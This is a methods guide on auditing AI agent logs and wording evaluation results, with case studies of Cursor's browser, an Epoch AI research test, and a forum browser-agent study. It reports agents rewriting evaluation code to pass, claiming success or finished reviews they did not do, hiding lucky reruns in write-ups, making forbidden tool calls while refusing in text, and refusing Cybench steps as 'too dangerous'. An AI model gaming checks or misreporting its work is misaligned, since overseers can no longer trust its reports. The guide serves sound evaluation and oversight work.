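| Every human message, approval and restart | Help without which the agent would have failed |

Instructions are easy to record incompletely because they come from the benchmark, the scaffold and sometimes the model's provider. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs and found that two sets of instructions conflicted. The instructions in AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, were to return a blank answer if the agent could not find the information, but the scaffold's were to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some agents therefore explained why they were not answering, and the benchmark treated the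 explanation as their answer. Anyone who had recorded only the benchmark's instructions would have blamed the model for not leaving the answer blank.

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a safety benchmark whose error messages included a folder path containing the word "benchmark". The model could have inferred from the path that it was in a test, and researchers discovered this only later.

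A hosted model can change while keeping the same name. According to Kapoor and colleagues, this happened with DeepSeek R1 at the provider Together AI. The record should therefore include the date and time of every run and any version identifier the provider returns.

The record also has to cover runs that crashed or never produced an answer. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined 50 popular code repositories for training and testing agents. None reported the number of failed or skipped runs next to the score. Most dropped such runs without a visible count, and some scored them as ordinary failures. The paper proposes that every score come with a list of what it leaves out. For a small study, it is enough to say how many runs were started and why any were left out.

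### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

An agent that can run commands can usually edit any file in its workspace, which may include its own log and the tests that decide whether it succeeded. It might delete the log without any bad intent, for example while tidying up a folder. Kirgis and colleagues cite cases in which agents rewrote the evaluation code so that it always reported success.

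The scaffold in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) takes all its evidence from sources that the agents cannot alter. It records every tool call itself, saves a snapshot of the environment before and after the run, and loads the success checks only after the run ends. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) places a recording program between the agent and its tools and stores the log in a folder that the agent's user account cannot write to. A script then checks the agent's notes against the log for calls that the agent invented or left out. This confirms what the agent did but does not verify its stated reasons.

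An unaltered log can still be incomplete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which an agent's log carries a valid digital signature and records three emails with attachments. The mail gateway, a separate system, shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged tools, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. The paper classifies the question of whether the fourth email broke the rules as "undecidable", and researchers should likewise report when the evidence doesn't settle a point.

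A small team can get most of this protection with little effort by running the scaffold under a different user account from the agent's, copying the tests in after the agent has stopped, and grading a saved copy of the final files. The team can also check the token counts in the logs against the provider's bill, which the agent can't edit.

### From sentence to event

With a complete record, the team can check the draft report one claim at a time. Suppose the draft reads, "In 9 of 12 runs, the agent fixed the bug without help, usually after writing a test that reproduced it." That sentence contains four factual claims.

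| Claim | Event to find in the logs | Check outside the logs | Contrary cases to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team did 12 runs | 12 starting prompts | The provider's bill | Runs in discarded folders |
| The agent fixed the bug in 9 | The edit that fixed it, in each of the 9 | The original tests, run on the final files | Fixes that work only for the tested inputs |
| It had no help | No human message after the start | The team's notes on restarts and approvals | Any restart, hint or approval |
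| It usually wrote a test first | A new test before the first edit to the code | The new test, run on the original code, where it should fail | Successful runs without such a test |

If only five of the nine successful runs contain a test that fails on the original code, the report should use "in five of the nine successful runs" instead of "usually".

The agent's closing summary is not evidence for any of these claims. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) treats the agent's plan, final report and tool calls as separate records, and translates all three into the same six types of action so that a program can compare them. *QUACK* (2026) similarly checks the claims that agents make about where they have been in a game of hidden roles. A language model extracts each claim, and an ordinary program compares it with the game's event log. Limiting the model to extraction is a good idea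 for any report, because the comparison itself then gives the same answer every time.

A tool call in the log shows that the agent tried something, but not that it worked. Evidence of the outcome has to come from the environment. In one case in *VeriCUA* (2026), a user asked for one video, and the agent recorded three clips and claimed to have finished. Two other automatic checkers passed the run, but the media files on the machine showed the mistake. This was a silent failure, a run in which the agent did not do the task but reported success. The same two checkers also failed a run in which the agent had queued items in the right order, which only the app's database could confirm. Teams that delete the machine as soon as a run ends cannot make either correction.

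The next step is to look for cases that contradict the report. Dubois and colleagues suggest several places to start:

- successful runs with suspiciously few steps, which may have used a shortcut
- runs that came close to a time or token limit
- tasks on which repeated attempts had very different scores
- agents that solved hard tasks and failed easy ones

The best results also deserve a close look, since rule-breaking runs took the top places in the flight-delay study.

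Searches like these find only problems that somebody has thought of, so the team should also read some logs from beginning to end. It can read all of them if there are only a dozen, but otherwise it should pick logs with a random number generator, because people tend to open the ones that already interest them. Random sampling also lets the team calculate how likely it is to have missed a problem. Suppose it has 200 logs, reads 30 at random and finds no sign of cheating. If 17 of the 200 contained cheating, a sample of 30 would miss all of them about 5.6 percent of the time. The sample makes widespread cheating unlikely, but it can't rule out a dozen cases.

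The report should then state which parts of the logs nobody read, for example: "We chose 30 of the 200 logs at random and read them in full. We searched the other 170 for changes to the test files but did not read the model's reasoning in those logs."

### When a model reads the logs

Many of the 6,390 logs in UK AISI's review were longer than 10,000 words, so reading all of them by hand was out of the question. Teams in this position usually have a language model label the logs. Dubois and colleagues describe seven steps for doing so and illustrate them with runs on Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity tasks:

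1. Define the purpose. They wanted to know whether unexpectedly low scores were valid.
2. Organise the logs in a database, with the same fields for every run.
3. Explore the logs by hand. In some low-scoring runs, the agent had called a step "too dangerous" or had stopped halfway.
4. Turn the general question into one about a visible signal, here whether refusals caused the failures.
5. Build a scanner, which is a program or a prompted model that labels each log. A search for words such as "sorry" missed many refusals, so they wrote a prompt with four categories, from an earnest attempt to a persistent refusal.
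6. Validate the scanner against human labels.
7. Use the results, for instance to count refusals by model or to repeat the affected runs.

Kirgis and colleagues give four principles that overlap with these steps: choosing what the check is for, making sure the logs contain the information it needs, validating the labels against human judgments, and measuring how the labels relate to the scores.

The purpose of a log search determines which errors matter most. If a team is looking for an agent that deletes a database, it should accept many false alarms to miss nothing, since a person can dismiss a false alarm quickly. If it wants to report how often something happens, false alarms and misses both distort the rate.

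A team should count a behaviour separately in successful and failed runs before blaming it for a result. Cheating that occurs only in failed runs, for example, has not inflated the score. Even then, the definition of the behaviour can create a difference between the two groups. On AssistantBench, the model that read the logs for Kapoor and colleagues reported an obstacle in the environment, such as a browser crash, in 56 percent of failed runs and 2 percent of successful ones. Most of that difference may come from the definition, which covered only runs that ended without a final answer and so could hardly succeed.

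This kind of definition belongs in a rubric, a written procedure for assigning each label. A question such as "Did the agent cheat?" is too vague, because two careful readers could disagree about what counts as cheating. Kirgis and colleagues used a rubric with narrower questions to find faulty benchmark tasks. Did the agent fail? Did it follow the written policy? Did it do what the user asked? Does the answer key conflict with the policy or the database, or does the request have more than one reasonable interpretation? The model may attribute the failure to the task only if every answer is yes.

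Dubois and colleagues also recommend having the model quote the relevant lines, since models sometimes report content that isn't in the log, and explain its reasoning before choosing a label. How much of the log to show the model at once depends on the behaviour. UK AISI got more reliable labels from single messages than from whole logs, but a refusal scanner may need the whole log, because an agent can refuse at first and comply later.

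Two numbers describe how well the labels match those of people:

precision = flagged logs that really show the behaviour / all flagged logs

recall = flagged logs that really show the behaviour / all logs that show it

Suppose a model flags 40 of 400 logs for cheating. A person checks all 40 and confirms 30, so the precision is 0.75. The person also reads 36 of the 360 unflagged logs, chosen at random, and finds two more cases. That suggests the model missed about 20 cases among the 360, which makes the total 50 and the recall 0.6. The best estimate of the cheating rate is 50 in 400, or 12.5 percent, rather than the 10 percent that the model flagged. Recall is less certain than precision. The exact interval for 2 in 36 runs from about 0.7 to 19 percent, so recall could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9.

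Many teams measure only precision, because finding missed cases means reading long logs that the model did not flag. Kapoor and colleagues had people check between 31 and 49 logs for each of three rubrics and found precisions of 0.87 to 1.00, but they acknowledge that they did not measure recall. Their flags are therefore good evidence that the behaviours occurred, though the true rates could be much higher than the flagged ones.

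Precision also depends on how common the behaviour is. Suppose a model catches 90 percent of real cases and wrongly flags 5 percent of clean logs. On a test set where half the logs are real cases, its precision is 95 percent. Among 1,000 logs with 10 real cases, it flags 9 of those and about 50 clean logs, so its precision is 15 percent. A report should not present precision measured on a balanced test set as if it applied to the full collection.

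The people who label the logs should not see the model's labels or know what result the team expects. They also have to label logs that nobody used to write the rubric. In the Cybench example, the model's labels for whether the agent had refused almost perfectly matched human labels on 400 samples. Dubois and colleagues then noticed that some agents gave up by calling the task unsolvable, so they added this to the rubric and repeated the comparison on the same samples. The change made sense, but measuring the new rubric's accuracy would require new samples.

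Human labels are especially important when the agent's own account could mislead the model that reads it. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans can't fight AI with AI* that, in a 2026 investigation, AI models reading agents' logs sometimes adopted the agents' viewpoint.

### Faults in the tests

Checking the logs often reveals a fault in the test rather than the agent. In τ-bench Airline, an agent acts as an airline's customer service representative. It talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and must follow a written policy. Kirgis and colleagues examined the logs of 13 models on the benchmark's 50 tasks. They started with tasks that almost no agent solved and tasks on which better models did worse than weaker ones. They had two models look for faults, then checked the tasks by hand.

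They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Excluding the faulty tasks raised the average pass^5 (five successes out of five) from 20.8 to 40.0 percent. These averages imply that pass^5 on the excluded tasks was about 1.6 percent.

The audit is convincing evidence that the original score was too low, since each excluded task has a specific fault that others can check. But the agents would not necessarily score 40.0 percent on a repaired benchmark, because some of them might still fail the repaired tasks. The rubric also covered only failed runs, so the audit would have missed tasks that gave credit for wrong answers, and correcting those would lower the score.

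The same audit shows why people have to confirm what a model flags. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, including 12 of the 25 sound ones, with a precision of 0.66 and a recall of 0.92. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, with a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.96. For comparison, flagging all 50 tasks would have given a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 1. People also disagreed with each other, as a separate manual audit by researchers at Amazon reached the same verdict on only 41 of the 50 tasks.

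Kapoor and colleagues found a fault that raised scores in the same benchmark. Its official code included an agent whose prompt contained worked examples, some of which were actual test tasks. The researchers had spent about $1,000 on runs with this agent before they found the leak through an automated reading of the logs, and they discarded all of those results. They could not have detected the leak from the scores alone, because a better agent would also have raised them.

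The logs also contained eight cases in which agents working on AssistantBench came across the answers online. In one, GPT-4.1 found the answer in a paper's summary but tried to solve the task without it. A report should count how often agents found an answer separately from how often they used one.

Scoring errors can also make a model look worse. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of tasks used by METR, that understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16 percent. On CORE-Bench, the grader accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers, which understated Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 17 percent. A team that checks only surprisingly good results would miss errors like these.

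### One set of records, several scores

Sometimes nothing is broken and the score still depends on a choice that the report doesn't mention. Masters and colleagues took outputs that other researchers had released and scored them again under different rules, without running any agent:

| Benchmark | Choice of rule | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| MLE-Bench (machine learning competitions) | A pass means beating the median entry, or winning gold | 20.9 points |
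| τ-bench | Compare the final database, or the tool calls | 16.9 points |
| BrowseComp (hard web searches) | A fixed rule or a language model judges the answer | 4.2 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | Count missing fixes as failures, or leave them out | 2.3 points of a 15.6-point gap between two agents |
| GPQA (science questions) | How a program extracts the answer | 1.0 point |
| HumanEval (short programs) | Which program runs the tests | 0.6 points |

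The largest effect is on MLE-Bench, where the same entries pass 34.2 percent of the time under the first rule and 13.3 percent under the second. This is also the least surprising effect, because gold medals should be rarer than above-median results, so the gap is a reason to define "pass" rather than a sign of error. The τ-bench result is more worrying, because both rules are meant to measure whether the agent did its job, yet switching from one to the other reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

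Researchers can also use released logs to answer questions the original team didn't ask. One benchmark recorded whether agents refused harmful requests in their written replies. Masters and colleagues compared those replies with the tool calls in the same records. Of 4,855 responses with safe text, 1,002 (20.6 percent) included a forbidden tool call. In nearly all of these, the agent made the call while refusing in its written reply.

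### Objections to checking logs

The most common objection to checking the logs is cost. UK AISI paid about £30 per question to have a model scan 90 logs. At that rate, asking one question about all 6,390 logs would cost about £2,100. This is probably an overestimate, since the 90 logs came from failed attempts that had used up their whole token budget. Some checks don't require a language model, including the plot that revealed the refusing model. Free software such as Inspect Scout, described in UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, also reduces the work. For an experiment with a dozen runs, checking the logs mainly takes a few days of somebody's time.

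Kirgis and colleagues argue that reading a few logs closely is worth more than paying for more runs. This is plausible when the aim is to find faults, because a broken grader will still be broken in the next run. It doesn't hold for estimating a success rate, because rereading a log doesn't increase the sample size.

Another objection is that using one unreliable model to check another only moves the problem. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a log is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, but their own precision figures show the limits of that reply. The reply works when the model only suggests cases and a person confirms them, as in the τ-bench audit. If a report uses the model's unconfirmed labels to calculate a rate, the objection still applies unless the report also gives their precision and recall.

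An agent that succeeds through an unexpected shortcut has still succeeded if the report claims only that it got the answer. But most readers want to know how the agent will do on their own tasks, where nobody has posted the answers online. Outcomes can also hide differences that matter to these readers. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5 on the sound τ-bench tasks, but the logs showed that customers could talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's policy about four times as often as Gemini.

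No check covers everything, because providers may hide a model's reasoning, tools may fail to record an event, and a rubric can't include a problem that nobody has thought of. A partial check is still useful if the report describes what it covered, but a clean result is stronger evidence when the check was more likely to catch the problem.

Privacy is the hardest objection to answer, because the logs most worth checking often contain customers' messages, passwords or trade secrets. Publishing a benchmark's logs can also put its answers into the training data of later models. Kirgis and colleagues recommend removing identifying details and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest. Masters and colleagues add that a team should list what it removed and why, and state whether it is releasing a full log, a redacted one or only a summary.

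It's best to redact a copy of the logs and store the original safely. Giving each name or address its own label, such as "customer 1", and using it throughout lets readers follow who did what. The team should then recalculate its results from the redacted copy to check that the redaction didn't remove evidence readers need to verify its claims.

A team that can't release something can still describe it. UK AISI kept its system prompt secret to protect future tests, but reported that the prompt was 144 words long and contained an instruction to work without user input and a description of the available tools. It also withheld the models' names and its real tasks, and published only invented examples of the tasks. These details let outsiders judge whether the setup was reasonable, though not repeat the experiment.

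## How far a log check should change belief

A log check rarely settles whether a claim is true, because any check passes some false claims and rejects some true ones. How much the result should change a reader's mind depends on how often each error occurs and how likely the claim was to be true before the check.

### What a clean check is worth

Suppose agents report 1,000 successes, of which 700 are real. A log check flags 80 percent of the false reports and 5 percent of the true ones.

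| Result of the check | Real successes | False reports | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 665 | 60 | 92% |
| Flagged | 35 | 240 | 13% |
| All reports | 700 | 300 | 70% |

A clean check therefore raises the probability that a success is real from 70 to about 92 percent, and a flag lowers it to about 13 percent. The calculation is an application of Bayes' rule:

P(real | clean) = P(real) × P(clean | real) / P(clean) = 0.70 × 0.95 / 0.725 = 0.917

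The update is easier to calculate in odds. The odds that a reported success is real start at 7 to 3. A clean log check is 0.95/0.20 = 4.75 times as likely for a real success as for a false one, so it multiplies the odds by 4.75. A flag multiplies them by 0.05/0.80, or 1/16. If an agent ends every run by reporting success, its report is equally likely whether or not the run succeeded. The report therefore multiplies the odds by 1, and the probability stays at 70 percent however confident the report sounds.

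The starting share varies a lot between tasks. NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 agents to review collections of files, then compared their final reports with the logs. In two thirds of the runs, the agent never opened some of the files, and in about four fifths of those runs it didn't tell the user. Assuming the agents also mentioned no gaps after complete reviews, only about 38 percent of the reports that mentioned no gaps followed a complete review. The share was lower for research papers written by AI. EconoTimes reported in *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) that the researchers examined 135 papers, so they found no such problems in 16 percent.

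The same check would change these starting shares as follows:

| Share real beforehand | After a clean check | After a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 47% | 1% |
| 38% | 75% | 4% |
| 70% | 92% | 13% |
| 95% | 99% | 54% |

When 95 percent of reports are real, even a flagged report is slightly more likely to be real than false, so a team should look at the run again before discarding it.

How much a clean result should raise belief also depends on what share of false reports the check catches. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured this share for language models that look for errors in policy research papers. The best models caught about 30 percent of errors eighteen months earlier, five in six by February 2026 and 99 percent by July. In the example with 700 real successes, a clean result would raise the probability that a success is real from 70 to 76 percent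 if the check catches 30 percent of false reports, and to 99.6 percent if it catches 99 percent. Agent logs are not research papers, so a team can't assume its own check catches 99 percent. If a small sample of its own logs puts the rate anywhere between 30 and 90 percent, the probability after a clean result could be anywhere from 76 to 96 percent.

A second check of the same quality would raise the probability from 92 percent to 98, but only if the two checks make their mistakes independently. Two language models reading the same log will both miss a failure the log doesn't record, and the probability then stays at 92 percent. It is usually better to look at different evidence, such as the files the agent left behind.

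### Whether it happened and how often it would happen

All these probabilities concern whether a reported event took place, not how often it would happen again. A team could verify every line of the App Store run's log and still have only one run, with an interval of 2.5 to 100 percent for the success rate.

Repeating the runs, by contrast, reduces random error but doesn't correct a faulty grader. Suppose a grader passes every correct answer but also some wrong ones, so that 30 percent of the answers it passes are wrong. If it passes 8 of 10 runs, and later 80 of 100, the true success rate is about 56 percent in both cases. The 95 percent Wilson interval for 8 of 10 is 49 to 94 percent, which includes the true rate. For 80 of 100 it is 71 to 87 percent, which doesn't. The extra runs make the team more confident in a wrong answer because the grader makes the same kind of error throughout.

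If the team instead checks the ten logs and finds two false successes, it has 6 successes in 10 runs and an interval of 31 to 83 percent. The count is now right, but the interval is still wide. For an answer that is both correct and precise, the team has to fix the grader and then do more runs.

Repeated reports of success don't reliably show that the agent succeeded even once. If each of three reported successes has a 30 percent chance of being false, independently of the others, the chance that all three are false is only 2.7 percent. If a single fault in the grader causes the false reports, that chance could be close to 30 percent.

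Checking logs can also reduce the amount of data. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated in some runs, and then recalculated the model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half of the time. Discarding the runs with cheating removed the data for several long tasks. According to R&D World, the new estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of its figures for the model a robust measurement.

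### Six kinds of support

A reader usually can't work out a probability, because nobody has measured how reliable the source is. But it is possible to rank the kinds of support a report may offer, from weakest to strongest:

| Support | What it adds | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own summary | A claim that someone can check | The agent might have written the same after a failure |
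| The experimenter's summary | A person who answers for the claim | The person may have trusted the agent's summary |
| Chosen excerpts from the log | Some of the events themselves | The rest of the log may contradict them |
| Complete logs | The failures, retries and human help | Some events may be missing, and a logged action may have had no effect |
| An independent check of the final state | Evidence that the result exists and works | The check may test the wrong thing, or a person may have done the work |
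| A rerun by others | Evidence that the result doesn't depend on one team or one lucky run | The others may use the same faulty grader |

A polished summary can differ greatly from the material behind it. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that an automated reviewer's verdicts on AI-written papers cannot be trusted on their own. Reviews that also covered the files behind the papers exposed three kinds of failure.

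Complete logs are most useful when readers can navigate them. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a project in which agents wrote 936 studies and kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files they came from. A reader can use such a link to check that an agent didn't invent a number, though the experiment that produced the file may still have been badly designed.

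Logs often contain the model's written reasoning, but the agent might have acted the same way without it. Few teams restart enough runs with the reasoning changed or deleted to find out whether it affected what the agent did. A report should therefore say "the agent wrote that the tests were too slow, and then deleted them" rather than "the agent deleted the tests because they were too slow".

Checking the final state avoids relying on the agent's account, but it depends on choosing the right test. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the projects' maintainers would reject many of the fixes that pass SWE-bench's tests.

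A rerun by others is the only one of the six that also increases n, though a single rerun raises it only from 1 to 2. The people who do the rerun should be free to publish what they find, and the report should state any limits on this. For example, METR discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The ranking is rough because different kinds of support resolve different doubts. Compiling a program shows whether it works, which the logs may leave unclear, but it can't show that the agent tried forty times or copied the idea from elsewhere. In each of the next two cases, one kind of inspection corrected a claim that a reader of the summary would probably have believed.

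### Cursor's browser

In January 2026, the coding company Cursor announced that its agents had written a web browser. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* described hundreds of agents working for close to a week on "building a web browser from scratch" and producing over a million lines of code. It linked to the code and showed the browser on screen. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, posted that the browser "kind of works" and that the agents had run for a week without human intervention. His post had over 6 million views, according to Goldman's *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (2026). As quoted in Briefly's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*, his post also gave the size as three million lines and listed a "custom JS VM", a program for running the JavaScript code in web pages.

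Readers had two experimenters' summaries and a chosen excerpt, but they also had the code, so they could check the final state themselves. On 16 January, embedding-shapes tried to compile the browser and got 34 errors (*Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, 2026). The project's own automated builds were failing too, and none of the last 100 commits (saved changes to the code) compiled cleanly. The project had no build instructions and no version marked as working. embedding-shapes concedes that Cursor's post never states outright that the browser works.

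Three days later, a different outsider got the browser to run. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a commentary named after Cursor's post, Willison (2026) describes following build instructions that Cursor had just added. The browser showed Google's home page with badly styled buttons and a huge stray plus sign, while Willison's own site looked mostly correct.

These findings are compatible. Lin later explained in *Towards self-driving codebases* that the agents were allowed to leave small errors for one another to fix, because requiring every commit to be correct had slowed everything down. The code was therefore "perhaps rarely completely clean". At their peak, the agents made about 1,000 commits an hour, so the last 100 could represent as little as six minutes of work. Because those commits were consecutive, one unfixed error could break them all. A broken build on 16 January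 is nearly as likely if the browser had worked on and off as if it had never worked. The broken build is good evidence that Cursor had not published a usable version, but weak evidence for the critique's suggestion that the browser never compiled.

Willison's test shows that the code worked on 19 January, after Cursor had responded to the criticism, but it doesn't show whether the agents or a person made the final repairs.

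Inspection most weakened the claim that the project was built "from scratch". nindalf, a forum commenter, found existing libraries for parsing HTML, parsing CSS and running JavaScript in the project's list of dependencies, and called the result "just servo", referring to an existing browser engine. That goes too far, since a dependency list doesn't show how much of the work each library does. Willison took the obvious display errors as a sign that the agents had not simply wrapped an existing engine. But in an interview, *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), Lin confirmed that the agents had chosen nearly all the dependencies. These included Taffy, which calculates two common kinds of page layout, and QuickJS, which runs JavaScript. The agents were also writing their own JavaScript engine, but it didn't work yet, and one agent had switched JavaScript off.

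Lin called the use of outside libraries an oversight in the instructions, and the instructions for a later run named the libraries that agents must not use. Lin also said that the system needed no human help once it had started, but that the team changed its instructions between runs. The code can't confirm or refute this, but the logs could, because Cursor recorded every agent message and command with a timestamp.

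The published figures for the browser's size also differ. Lin's announcement gives over one million lines, Truell's post gives three million, and a later retelling in R&D World gives 1.3 million, written in six days. The counts may cover different files. A report can avoid this confusion by stating the version and how the lines were counted.

After inspection, the project shows only that agents once wrote most of a browser that used some existing libraries and could display real pages with visible faults. In July 2026, *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) compared older and newer groups of agents on a different task, rebuilding the database program SQLite. It tested the method again but did not repeat the browser project.

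### Epoch AI's test of inventing a training method

Running the finished product could not have revealed the problem in this case. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment on whether agents can invent a new way of training language models. The experiment compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither of the two models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had seen the SDPO paper. Each was asked to beat a strong existing method, with 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

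Both agents reported what looked like progress, but the logs showed that when they got stuck, they had repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest results. The same effect makes the best of five equally good prompts look better than it is. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the measures, and Sol's didn't mention them at all.

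Without the lucky reruns, Fable 5's method brought no improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the gain from SDPO but made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar training times and counted only the legitimate part, the figure fell to 15 percent.

The write-ups also gave long descriptions of new methods that did little, and they barely acknowledged the earlier work they drew on. Owen and Bye note that none of this was directly untrue. A reader who checked each sentence separately might have accepted them all. Somebody found the omissions only by comparing the write-ups with everything the agents had done and written.

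Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score of any model and did not mention SDPO. But its log shows that it searched the code it had been given for "SDPO", and it built its method from a partial version of SDPO. The score was real, but Owen and Bye attribute most of it to memory, so it is poor evidence that the model invented its method.

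The logs do not establish why the agents inflated their results. Both models' reasoning shows that they recognised the reruns would raise their scores falsely. Owen and Bye think this is probably reward hacking, but they leave open how far it reflects intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. They are right to go no further. The log supports the claim that the agent wrote that it was fishing for better checkpoints but barely mentioned the reruns in its write-up, and this is serious enough without a motive.

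The experiment used only one human invention, SDPO, as its target, and careful inspection of the logs can't make up for that. The experiment supports the claim that these agents did not match SDPO under these conditions, but it can't show how often they would match other inventions. Owen and Bye call the results early and plan to repeat the method on more cases.

### Wording for checked and unchecked results

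Readers can make these adjustments themselves if the report states what the team checked and what it found. The examples below describe an agent that fixes bugs and reports whether it succeeded.

| How much the team checked | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Everything | "The agent fixed the bug in 6 of 10 runs. It reported success in 8, but in two of those the original tests failed on the final files. We read all ten logs in full and ran the tests ourselves. Nobody outside our team has repeated the experiment." |
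| A part | "The agent reported success in 80 of 100 runs. We checked 20 of those reports, chosen at random, and 6 were false. We therefore estimate that about 56 of the 80 were real (95% interval: about 37 to 70). We did not check the 20 runs that the agent reported as failures." |
| Nothing | "The agent reported success in 8 of 10 runs. We have not compared these reports with the logs or the final files, so we don't know how many of the bugs it fixed." |

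The verb matters most where space is short, as in a title or a social media post. "The agent reported fixing 8 bugs" is slightly longer than "the agent fixed 8 bugs", but only the first is justified if nobody has checked the fixes.

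## A worked example: reporting 160 runs of a browser agent

In 2026, a researcher working alone posted a study of a browser agent on a public forum. The researcher is candid about the study's weaknesses and gives enough numbers to recompute most of its claims. Doing so shows that some of the claims are weaker than the researcher thought and one is stronger.

The agent reads a web page as visible text and a numbered list of things it can click or type into. At each step it chooses an action, such as clicking element 4, and writes a reason for it. When it stops, it makes a final claim about the result. The author's scaffold then checks the page against a success condition that the author set before the run and never showed to the agent. The agent can pass, fail and report failure (an honest failure), or fail and report success (a silent failure).

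The main experiment ran two models, Mistral Small and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, 20 times each on four tasks:

| Task | Mistral Small: silent failures | Mistral Small: passes | gpt-oss-120b: silent failures | gpt-oss-120b: passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log in to a website | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Count elements up to a target | 18 | 2 | 20 | 0 |
| Dynamic controls | 20 | 0 | 19 | 1 |
| Delete elements until one is left | 12 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
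| Total | 50 | 25 | 41 | 39 |

The other five runs, all by Mistral Small on the deletion task, reached the step limit before the agent drew any conclusion.

### No honest failures

The author's main finding is that none of the 160 runs ended in an honest failure. The count is right, but only a failed run can end in an honest failure, so the finding is zero out of 96 rather than zero out of 160. The author also writes that every failure was labelled a success, but this is true of only 91 of the 96 failed runs. The other five were unfinished and ended with no report.

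The author concludes that the agent's report carries no information about whether it did the work, which is very nearly true. If the 64 successful runs also ended with a report of success, then 155 of the 160 runs did, and 41 percent of those reports were correct, compared with a success rate of 40 percent across all runs.

These results depend on the hidden check being right, and there is a reason to doubt it. The counting and dynamic-controls tasks account for 77 of the 91 silent failures, and only 3 of their 80 runs passed. When almost no runs pass a task, the task itself may be faulty, as Kirgis and colleagues found with the airline benchmark. The author states what counts as success for only one of the four tasks, the login task, in which the page must show a "Logout" link afterwards. If the counting check required something that the instructions left out, many of the silent failures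 would be grading errors. Excluding the counting and dynamic-controls tasks leaves 14 silent failures in 80 runs. The author published the raw logs, so an outsider could settle this by grading a few dozen runs by hand.

The finding is also weak evidence about other tasks. Zero out of 96 gives an upper bound of 3 percent on the share of honest failures, but only for this mixture of tasks and models. All the failures came from three tasks, so the sample size for a claim about browser tasks in general is closer to 3.

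Larger studies show that agents do sometimes admit failure. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 1,730 failed runs of customer-service agents. The agents acknowledged failure in 44 percent of the runs and claimed success in 36 percent; the rest were ambiguous. On a second benchmark, Advani found two agent designs that always record "success" when they finish, even when they fail. If the browser agent's scaffold worked that way, the scaffold would explain the absence of honest failures.

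One of the author's other experiments makes that unlikely. The author ended the session partway through the login task by clearing the cookies and reloading the page. In 18 of 20 runs (95 percent Wilson interval 70 to 97 percent), Mistral Small noticed that the login page had come back and reported the failure. So the scaffold allowed honest reports, at least from this model.

The author suggests that agents report obvious failures and miss subtle ones. This is plausible, but the task changed along with the kind of failure. The honest reports came from the login task, and the silent failures in the main experiment came from the other three tasks. Causing an obvious error during the counting task would help separate the two explanations.

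Another study found the same general pattern. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) altered seven websites in ways that a competent user could work around. For example, a site might show a "Saved" message for a change that never reached the server. They scored each run on the data the site had stored. For each of the six text-reading agents they tested, between 54 and 85 percent of the runs that the agent declared finished had failed. The figure in the forum study is 59 percent (91 of 155). The similarity means little, because Yin and colleagues set out to make their websites difficult, but their results make it less likely that the whole pattern comes from a bug in one person's code.

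### The rate that seemed to move

The author's most detailed results come from a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, which is not part of the 160 runs. On the login task, it typed the username and password, clicked the login button and saw the "Logout" link. It correctly wrote that the link indicated a successful login. Then it clicked the link, which logged it out. The page showed "Login" again, and the agent's final claim was "Login link is present, indicating a successful login."

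The author ran this task in eight sessions with the same code and prompt at temperature 0. The share of silent failures ranged from 10 to 60 percent. The author concluded that the rate was unstable and that any single figure would be one draw from a wide distribution.

Small samples vary a lot even when the true rate is fixed. The eight sessions contain 34 silent failures in 89 runs, or 38.2 percent. At that rate, the results of ten-run sessions have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. A chi-square test compares the observed differences between sessions with the differences that chance would produce. With x silent failures in a session of n runs, and p for the overall rate, it adds up over the sessions

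(x − np)² / (np(1 − p))

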